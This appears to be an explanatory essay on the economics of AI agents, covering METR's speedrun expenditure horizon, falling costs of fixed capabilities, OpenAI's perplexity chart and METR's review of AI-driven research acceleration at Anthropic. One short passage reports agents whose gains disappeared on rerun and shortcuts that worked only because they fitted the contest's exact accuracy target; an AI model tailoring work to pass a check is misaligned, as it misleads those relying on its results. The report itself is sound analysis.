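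Evaluators would also need the prices customers actually pay and the cost per success, including the cost of checking. Beyond a model's 50% horizon, repeated attempts quickly become expensive. Suppose an agent's chance of failing stays constant for each hour of work. If it succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, it succeeds a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks and about 6% of the time on eight-hour tasks, so it needs an average of 2, 4 and 16 attempts per success. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to task length, the cost per hour of human work completed doubles from two-hour to four-hour tasks and quadruples from four-hour to eight-hour tasks. Falling prices per token would delay the point at which this agent became more expensive than a person, but a longer time horizon would delay it much more.

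### Tokens compared with human time

A person with ten times as long to work can usually do something like ten times as much. In 2026, Ord asked whether a model benefits as much from ten times as many tokens. METR's cost chart is poorly suited to answering this because it measures tasks by how long they take people, so human performance rises in a straight line by definition. A fairer test needs an outcome measured independently of human hours.

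The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money.

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind the other records from their code and discussions. Its estimates for the six known records were about 37% too low, so METR scaled up the rest. From the two methods, METR estimated roughly 16 hours per 1%, which it priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% barely changed as training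 time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so over that range ten times the human work produced about ten times the improvement. METR found this surprising and doubted that it would hold over a wider range.

Agents' gains did not scale this way. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to beat a March 2026 record that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could run experiments on 32 chips at once. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The newer models' solutions kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars, but the returns were roughly logarithmic. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

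METR says agents also did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones in two earlier tests of AI research skills, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025). On this evidence, agents gain less from extra tokens than people do from extra time, at least once the easy gains are gone.

METR explains the pattern with a comparison to apple-picking. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon picks all the apples it can reach, and later runs find the same few improvements again. So even if an agent can beat a person for $1,000, running it ten times may not beat a person for $10,000. A cheap hourly rate on small jobs does not imply a cheap rate on one big job made up of many small gains.

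### The expenditure horizon

METR makes this comparison with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. In Ord's terms, the horizon is the point where the agent's hourly cost has risen to the human rate. GPT-5 reached that point on METR's software tasks with two-hour tasks at about $240 each, while its expenditure horizon on the speedrun was $0.

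The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300, and Opus 4.8 had the highest. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. METR estimates that people have spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun, or $250,000 of work, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on its progress.

The size of the number depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own sensitivity check makes clear.

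| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, because it left out earlier research that contributors drew on and the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. Counting these would make the horizons longer. But the speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed the agents' changes, would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and METR's headline horizons do not adjust for this. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one", and described most of the others as just tweaking settings. Some shortcuts worked only because they fitted the contest's exact accuracy target.

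The agents' costs may also be higher than necessary. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have cut that cost by no more than 30%. Experiments cost this much partly because the agents had 32 chips available throughout, while the human contributors did much of their testing on one. Each of the two humans had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR expects a more efficient set-up to lower costs without changing the horizons dramatically, since the agents ran out of good ideas before they ran out of money.

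A company wouldn't want to spend the full expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% speedup for its first $500 and another 0.2% for the next $1,500. The first 1% would have cost $2,500 in human labour, so the company saves $2,000. The next 0.2% would have cost only $500 in human labour, so the company should go back to people after the first $500. If the agent finds nothing more after the 1.2%, its expenditure horizon is $3,000, because that is what the same progress would cost in human labour, but using it would never save more than $2,000. METR proposes this maximum saving as a second measure, which describes an agent's economic value better but is harder to estimate.

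The speedrun partly supports both Greenblatt and Ord. With the budget and the human price fixed, GPT-5 gains nothing and GPT-5.5 gains about 1%. This improvement at the same share of human cost is the upward movement Greenblatt describes. But on each model's own curve, larger gains take exponentially more money, while people's costs rise linearly, which is the problem Ord describes. If future agents' returns stopped diminishing faster than people's, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR notes that this would amount to automated AI research by many definitions. It would also be strong evidence against Ord's claim.

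METR tested only one problem, and its test did not include the newest models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Anthropic says that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps than its predecessor for similar performance, which would reduce its cost. Only an independent test could show whether it also finds ideas that Opus 4.8 could not.

Agents were far cheaper in another result from 2026. According to One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, used $251 in tokens to build a software package that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work, less than 3% of the hourly cost of METR's engineer. GPT-5 had cost about as much in total on a two-hour task that it failed half the time.

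The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's comes from one successful project and METR's is an average over many tasks, including failures. Agents may also be better at building a package from scratch than at finding another 1% improvement in a program that experts have worked on for two years. Still, the difference is at least 38-fold, and no plausible adjustment for a 50% failure rate would remove it. Long tasks need not be expensive. The cost seems to depend more on how hard the next improvement is to find than on how many hours the whole job would take.

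### What companies spend on agents

Most companies do not leave agents to work alone. METR expects a person who uses agents sensibly to outperform a person or an agent working alone, but it did not test this, and in some of its earlier work people with AI tools did worse than people without them. Company spending gives a rough idea of how much it costs to combine people and agents, but not how much they achieve together.

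OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates it charges outside customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The median had been $14 a day in late March, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. Measured in tokens, median use in OpenAI's research department was 56 times as high by June 2026 as in November 2025, according to an earlier OpenAI report.

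METR assumes that a junior AI researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At list prices, the median researcher's agents therefore cost about half a junior salary, and the agents of the researcher at the 90th percentile cost nearly six junior salaries. OpenAI presumably spends less, since it does not pay itself the list price, though it could have sold the same computing capacity to customers.

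These figures show spending per researcher, while Ord's argument is about spending per hour of work done. Spending per researcher could have risen fortyfold whatever happened to the hourly cost, because the amount of work the agents did may also have changed. At list prices, $600 of agent use a day would pay for itself if it saved a junior researcher about four hours. At the hourly cost in Epoch AI's example, the same $600 would buy at least 190 hours of human work. A typical researcher probably doesn't get that much useful work from agents, so agents in daily use are probably a good deal less efficient than the best demonstrations.

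OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight running hours each, for every workday of human labour in mid-August, and that agents' total running time had been lower than human working time until June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure adds up the time of agents running simultaneously, including those started by other agents, and does not mean that agents did three days' worth of human research. Some of the running time also goes to duplicated work, since adding agents brings diminishing returns.

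The two sets of figures give a rough estimate of the cost of an hour of running time. If a tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average across all researchers was at least $940. Spread over 24.8 agent-hours per workday, that is at least $38 an hour, provided both figures cover the same people and days. At that price, an agent breaks even with METR's $120-an-hour engineer if each hour it runs saves about 20 minutes of human work. Epoch AI's example cost about $18 per hour of running time and saved at least five hours of human work for each hour it ran. Only OpenAI could measure whether its agents save 20 minutes per hour. Its researchers' willingness to use them is weak evidence that they do, because the researchers do not pay the bill.

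By spring 2026, companies that pay for AI agents had begun to worry about the bill. Semafor's *AI tokens may be starting to rival labor costs* (2026) quotes Henry Ward, who runs the financial-software company Carta, as saying that start-ups now have to raise much more money for each employee, and that he sees no end to this. Charles Phillips, a co-founder of the private equity firm Recognize, said that unit costs were falling while total costs rose. That would be expected if agents were getting cheaper for each piece of work and companies were giving them much more of it. The higher total would still strain a company's budget, particularly if the extra work was worth less than the work agents did first.

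## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Ord's comparison of agents in the METR data used only models that were state of the art when they were released, so it shows what a new ability costs at launch. Denain's main objection, in his reply for Epoch AI, is that the price of reaching the same performance then falls quickly.

Prices were already falling before reasoning models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index on the price of models that perform as well as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. A million tokens from such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. Price per token has since become a poorer guide, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. A better measure is the cost of a fixed capability, meaning the price of reaching a given level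 of performance, tracked over time.

### Why the same answer gets cheaper

The cost of an answer is the number of tokens the model writes, times the compute per token, times the price of compute, so modest improvements compound. If a new model needs half as many tokens and a third as much compute per token, and compute is a quarter cheaper, the answer costs an eighth as much.

Distillation reduces the compute needed per token when the new model is smaller than the one it is trained to imitate. A model with a tenth of the weights needs roughly a tenth of the compute per token. Better training methods also let small models match larger, older ones.

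Developers can also train models to answer in fewer tokens. Denain cites Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. He adds that models seem to be getting rapidly better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out any working, so a problem that once needed a long chain of thought may now need a short one. But he suspects this improvement depends partly on larger models, whose tokens cost more.

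Several techniques make each token cheaper without changing the model much. A model spends much of its running time moving its weights through the chip's memory for every token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. The large model does no less calculation, but its chips spend less time waiting for memory.

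A model uses earlier text whenever it generates a token, so tokens late in a long chain of thought cost more than early ones. Sparse attention limits this to some of the earlier tokens. The model also caches its intermediate results for earlier text to avoid recalculating them. Paged attention stores the cache in small blocks, which wastes less memory and lets one chip serve more customers at once. Caching matters most for agents, because each step of a task uses the task's whole history as input.

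Better chips cut the price of compute itself, but slowly. Epoch AI has estimated that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, a fixed calculation would take almost nine years to become ten times cheaper.

### The FrontierMath example

Denain illustrates the combined effect with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, original mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting reached the same score with about 5 million. After accounting for the different prices per token, Denain estimates that the cost fell by a factor of roughly three in eight months.

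The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. The whole saving came from shorter reasoning, and an index of token prices would have shown a rise.

A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about 5.2x a year (3^1.5). That is at the bottom of the 5x to 10x a year that Denain gives as a very rough general trend. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, since a 2.5x fall would annualise to about 4x and a 3.5x fall to about 6.5x. It also comes from only two models on one test.

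He then supposes that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000 to do it. If the price fell 10x a year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell 5x a year, it would be $10,000 and then $2,000. If an engineer needed 80 hours at METR's rate of $120 an hour, the work would cost $9,600, and the AI would become cheaper after about nine months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one.

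### Cheaper old results, dearer new ones

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested this trend on many more models in *The Price of Progress*. To find what each model cost to run on Epoch AI's benchmarks, they multiplied the number of tokens it had used by historical token prices, which they took from archived copies of a price-comparison site covering April 2024 to November 2025. This cost includes the extra tokens that reasoning models write. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

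| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval | Same, open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | too few models |

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three tests that resembles the work companies give to agents, but its result rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, not only the best-value model at each date, the three rates dropped to 3.8x, 7.0x and 1.6x.

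Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, help separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. Many companies host the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. After removing the effect of better chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall in cost of about 3x a year to better algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation and better training data. They assumed that chip costs fall 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would raise their figure to about 3.5x.

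Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose by 3x to 18x a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point on a test takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The 3x to 18x range is rough because each test has only five to seven data points for record-holders.

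Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much slower scores improved when the cost of running the test was held constant. Among the best-value models, progress slowed by about half on GPQA Diamond, a fifth on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on OTIS Mock AIME. The AIME result may still be consistent with Ord's split, in which longer answers supplied 92% of Sonnet 3.7's gain on the same test, because Ord compared two models at a single point in time, while Gundlach and colleagues followed prices for 19 months. By their estimate, a model that cost $0.10 on AIME could match what a $1.00 model had scored about three months earlier. Longer answers could therefore have produced most of the gain at first, with the extra cost disappearing within months. This strongly supports Denain's objection, at least in mathematics.

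### A faster estimate, and a slowdown with age

*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Roodman and Luke Emberson (2026), finds a steeper decline. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks since 2023, in subjects including mathematics, science and chess. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. At that rate, Denain's $50,000 job would cost about $300 after two years.

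*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report and adds an extreme case. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents a question to reach a given level on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level for $0.0004 a question, which Roodman and Bye calculate as a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average.

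The decline slows over time. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls by about 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31x a year for the highest scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

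Nils Lehr, a reader of the summary, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so subsidy may explain some of the fall in price. But open models have also become cheaper, and the companies that host them have less reason to sell below cost, which limits how much subsidy can explain. Another reader argued that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than 13x a year. None of the benchmarks includes those costs, so they cannot be used to test this objection.

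The method also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users do not do this and so save less.

### What Zhu's price index adds

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute matched 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 to a capability scale built from thousands of benchmark scores. The price of an individual model fell only 7% a year. Across old and new models of equal capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one at a similar price, so a customer who stays with the old model gets almost none of the benefit.

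A 40% annual fall is a factor of only 1.7, well below the other estimates. Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale instead of following the cheapest. It also measures price per token rather than per answer, so it would miss a saving like the one on FrontierMath, where the number of tokens fell.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. An average rate over a short window therefore depends on which releases it includes, so it is a poor basis for predicting next year's prices.

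Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to what Ord's argument is about, but the result depended on which months were included.

| Months covered | Estimated yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

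The rows disagree partly because they use different statistical methods, not only because they cover different months. Every interval includes both a rise and a fall, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is the data. The source for tokens per task measured each model once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some score, too few to test their figure of 13x. The rate of decline is still unknown for tasks like those that companies pay for.

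### Limits on how far prices can fall

Denain thinks the decline in cost might slow. A model probably needs some minimum number of weights to be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, doing well on tasks like those they trained on but failing more often on others. Because they do unusually well on benchmarks, part of the measured fall in prices may reflect good test results rather than general ability.

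Zhu could test nine of the benchmarks that link the older and newer parts of the scale, and six of them behaved differently for models from different years. Developers training newer models on the questions could explain this, but so could other differences between the models. Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%, with an interval that now included no fall. Price estimates depend on the distances between models on the scale, which can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable.

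The cost of old capabilities may be falling slowly because small models are approaching a minimum size, or because competition has already removed the early profit margin. No one has separated the two explanations. Which one is right would matter a great deal for a capability that was still too expensive when its model reached the minimum size. Once developers can no longer shrink the model, further savings must come from shorter reasoning, cheaper token generation and better chips. With chips alone, a tenfold reduction would take almost nine years instead of one.

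### How long customers wait

The time until a new ability becomes affordable depends on how far its launch price is above what customers will pay. If the price falls by the same factor every year, the wait in years is

wait = log(launch price / affordable price) / log(yearly fall)

A capability that is ten times too expensive becomes affordable in 17 months if its price falls 5x a year, 12 months if it falls 10x, and 11 months if it falls 13x. One that is a hundred times too expensive takes twice as long. Even a very high launch price therefore delays use by a few years at most, as long as the price keeps falling at these rates.

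However, launch costs are also rising, so customers wait longer for each new result to become affordable. Suppose that the launch cost of the record result on a test triples every year, while the cost of any fixed result falls tenfold a year. If this year's record costs ten times what customers will pay, they wait one year. Next year's record starts at 30 times the affordable price and takes about 1.5 years, and the one after that starts at 90 times and takes almost two. Records set a year apart become affordable about a year and a half apart, so affordable performance improves about two-thirds as fast as record performance.

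In the least favourable case from Gundlach and colleagues, the launch cost of a record rises 18x a year, and the cost of matching that record then falls 5x a year. At those rates, records set one year apart become affordable 2.8 years apart. Ord's prediction that practical use will lag increasingly behind the headline results therefore holds even when prices fall quickly. It fails only if launch costs stop rising faster than what customers will pay. That could happen where new models take on larger jobs, as Greenblatt suspects, because customers will pay more for a larger job. The calculation assumes that the questions and the budget for each stay the same size.

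Prices in 2026 show both trends. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $3.14 per task on one widely used set of tests and that its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $3.69. Anthropic had cut one of the token charges for Fable 5.1 by 75%, but the model's longer reasoning and answers more than cancelled the saving. Meanwhile, mid-tier models offered about 90% of the flagships' capability for a sixth of the cost, though customers who needed the last 10% still had to pay the flagship price. *AI #188*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also presented GPT-6.1 Sol as close in quality to its flagship Astra at a much lower price. If independent tests confirm this, near-flagship quality became available at a lower price very soon after OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

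### What falling prices leave unpaid

Lower prices for existing abilities do not by themselves fund new ones. Training costs for frontier language models have risen about 3.5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Developers have to recover those costs from customers, and fast price declines leave them less time to do it. If a developer always had to match the cheapest competitor, sold the same number of answers each quarter, and saw the price fall 47% a quarter, it would earn nearly half of a new ability's total revenue in the first three months.

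Developers seldom cut their list prices that quickly, as Zhu's 7% figure shows, so the pressure comes from customers moving to newer models. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* doubts that a lead lasting only weeks or months can bring large profits. Growth in use could make up for falling prices, but if prices fall 13x a year, a developer would have to sell 13 times as much work to keep revenue level. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year, but some of those tokens come from longer chains of thought, so useful work grew by less.

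Cheaper inference does help with the next advance in one way. RL training consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, so the same money buys more RL. At the 4.6x yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found for open models, a fixed budget would buy ten times as much RL after about 18 months. That is an upper limit, because some of the improvement came from using smaller models, which doesn't help a developer training its largest model.

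## Gains from better pretraining and better algorithms

Ord's case relies on the assumption that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains by 2025, which left RL and longer answers as the main ways to improve a model. If a better base model still raises performance, a developer pays for that gain once, and the limits on RL matter less. The assumption looked sound in 2025, but data that OpenAI published in November 2026 give reasons to doubt it. METR's review of Anthropic also suggests that AI models may now be speeding up progress in a way that faster growth in training compute cannot explain.

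### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

By late 2024 the leading companies had almost stopped releasing very large models. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI, December 2024) noted that Google had not released one since announcing Gemini 1.0 Ultra more than a year earlier. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, then deleted the promise from its website. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations. According to The Information, an OpenAI model called Orion beat its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.

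OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a muted reception. GPT-5 followed that August, and Epoch AI found that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This seemed to suggest that OpenAI did not expect larger training runs to bring enough improvement to be worthwhile.

Another explanation was that large models worked but cost too much to sell. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat Opus on a number of benchmarks. A developer that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a model that sells for a fifth of the price has little reason to offer the large one. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, claimed that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed as well as expected for its size. According to the firm, Anthropic then used it to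 write training data for Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers during RL. On this account, customers benefited from the larger run only through a better Sonnet.

Outsiders had no good way to choose between the two accounts. Test scores reflect everything a developer does to a model, including RL, so they don't show how good the base model was.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity comes closer, because researchers can calculate it for the base model alone. They take text that the model has not trained on and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. In the example that Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses, the model reads "I really like" and the researcher looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities:

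log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

A token that the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a 10% chance contributes 2.30. Pretraining minimises the average per token on the training text, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is e raised to this average. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone calling a coin toss.

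In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities for some of the company's base models. He published them because he wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and agree on levels that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. The other columns here are calculated from his figures.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
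|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki associates these small differences with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought. The model at 0.76 began producing "groundbreaking results" on open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which ability would appear at which level, so his expectation for the range around 0.69 is an extrapolation with no theory behind it.

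### What OpenAI's chart shows

The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Denain has joined METR since he replied to Ord for Epoch AI. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

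Nearly all of the slow decline came from the first step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 0.08. The fitted line falls by 0.022 a year, which also comes to about 0.08 over the whole three and a half years. The models that OpenAI released over the next two years and nine months, up to GPT-5.2, mostly predicted code about as well as GPT-4. Marked improvement began with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. The model behind the mathematics results is 0.15 below GPT-4, a drop that would have taken almost seven years at the old rate. If the new rate held, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in about five or six months.

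The chart supports Ord's account of where progress came from between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's base models had barely improved in nearly three years, so its progress was coming from elsewhere. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a base model's perplexity, as Pachocki points out, so the gains that o1, o3 and GPT-5 made through RL and longer answers hardly appear on the chart.

GPT-4.5 is the exception to the flat stretch. Its log-perplexity was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. The larger run therefore produced a clearly better predictor, as the scaling of earlier years would suggest, but OpenAI went back to weaker base models afterwards. Cost is the most likely reason, since GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and RL on a smaller model was still cheap. Ord was right that developers had turned away from pretraining, but they probably did so because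 of cost, and they could reverse that choice.

Flat perplexity can also hide progress. If one model reaches 0.91 with a tenth of the compute another needs, the chart shows both at the same height. The fall in price at equal performance suggests that something like this happened between 2023 and 2025. Raschka, who argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was dull rather than stalled, wants to see the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis.

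That version would also help explain the steep part. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. The footnote doesn't say how much research and compute each contributed, and Ord's argument depends almost entirely on that. If larger runs produced the gain, OpenAI has found room to scale pretraining again, at a cost that will rise tenfold with each further step. If better methods produced it, the gain needn't run into the same limit.

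### Whether the curve's shape is real

Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might cause this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and with GPT-4o OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice as many distinct tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose one tokenizer treats a word as a single token, to which a model gives a 40% chance, while another splits it in two and the model gives the halves chances of 60% and 67%. The word is equally predictable either way, since 60% of 67% is 40%, but the log-perplexity is 0.92 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

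If o200k splits OpenAI's code into even 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The chart would then understate real progress by 0.05, more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Correcting for this would make the decline before 2026 steeper and cut the acceleration from sevenfold to roughly fourfold, but some acceleration would remain unless OpenAI also changed tokenizers in early 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI had already made the correction.

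With OpenAI's permission, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has since reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the text and so does not depend on how a tokenizer splits it.

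The test text is another weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data, which makes each score less certain, although an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all the models similarly because they are tested on the same text. A more serious concern is that the sample consists of code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that can still produce gains, and raising that share would probably lower loss more on code than on ordinary prose. Newer models may also have trained on more code written in the style of OpenAI's current codebase. Either change would make the recent fall in loss look larger than the general improvement in prediction.

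The lower limit on perplexity has the opposite effect. The limit exists because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what it is for this sample. As models approach it, their scores should improve more slowly even if the models keep getting better at the same rate, so a curve that gets steeper near the bottom is harder to dismiss. The sevenfold figure is probably too high, but tokenizers and sampling noise alone seem unlikely to have turned a flat curve into one this steep.

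### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has not published perplexity figures, but it let outsiders examine comparable data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They had Anthropic's historical data on pretraining, RL and training compute, test scores for unreleased models, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, only free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

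METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, under an agreement that let the company redact any non-public information. METR could still state its main conclusions, but it says readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

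The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

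METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025. Anthropic's training compute did keep growing, and presumably kept contributing to progress.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own models in research. It thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI help accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which is 38% of Anthropic's current progress. On these figures, the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help.

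### How firm the twofold figure is

The 95% interval covers only the statistical noise around one way of measuring. Other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

| Measurement | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9x |
| Anthropic's own figure, from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4x |
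| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |

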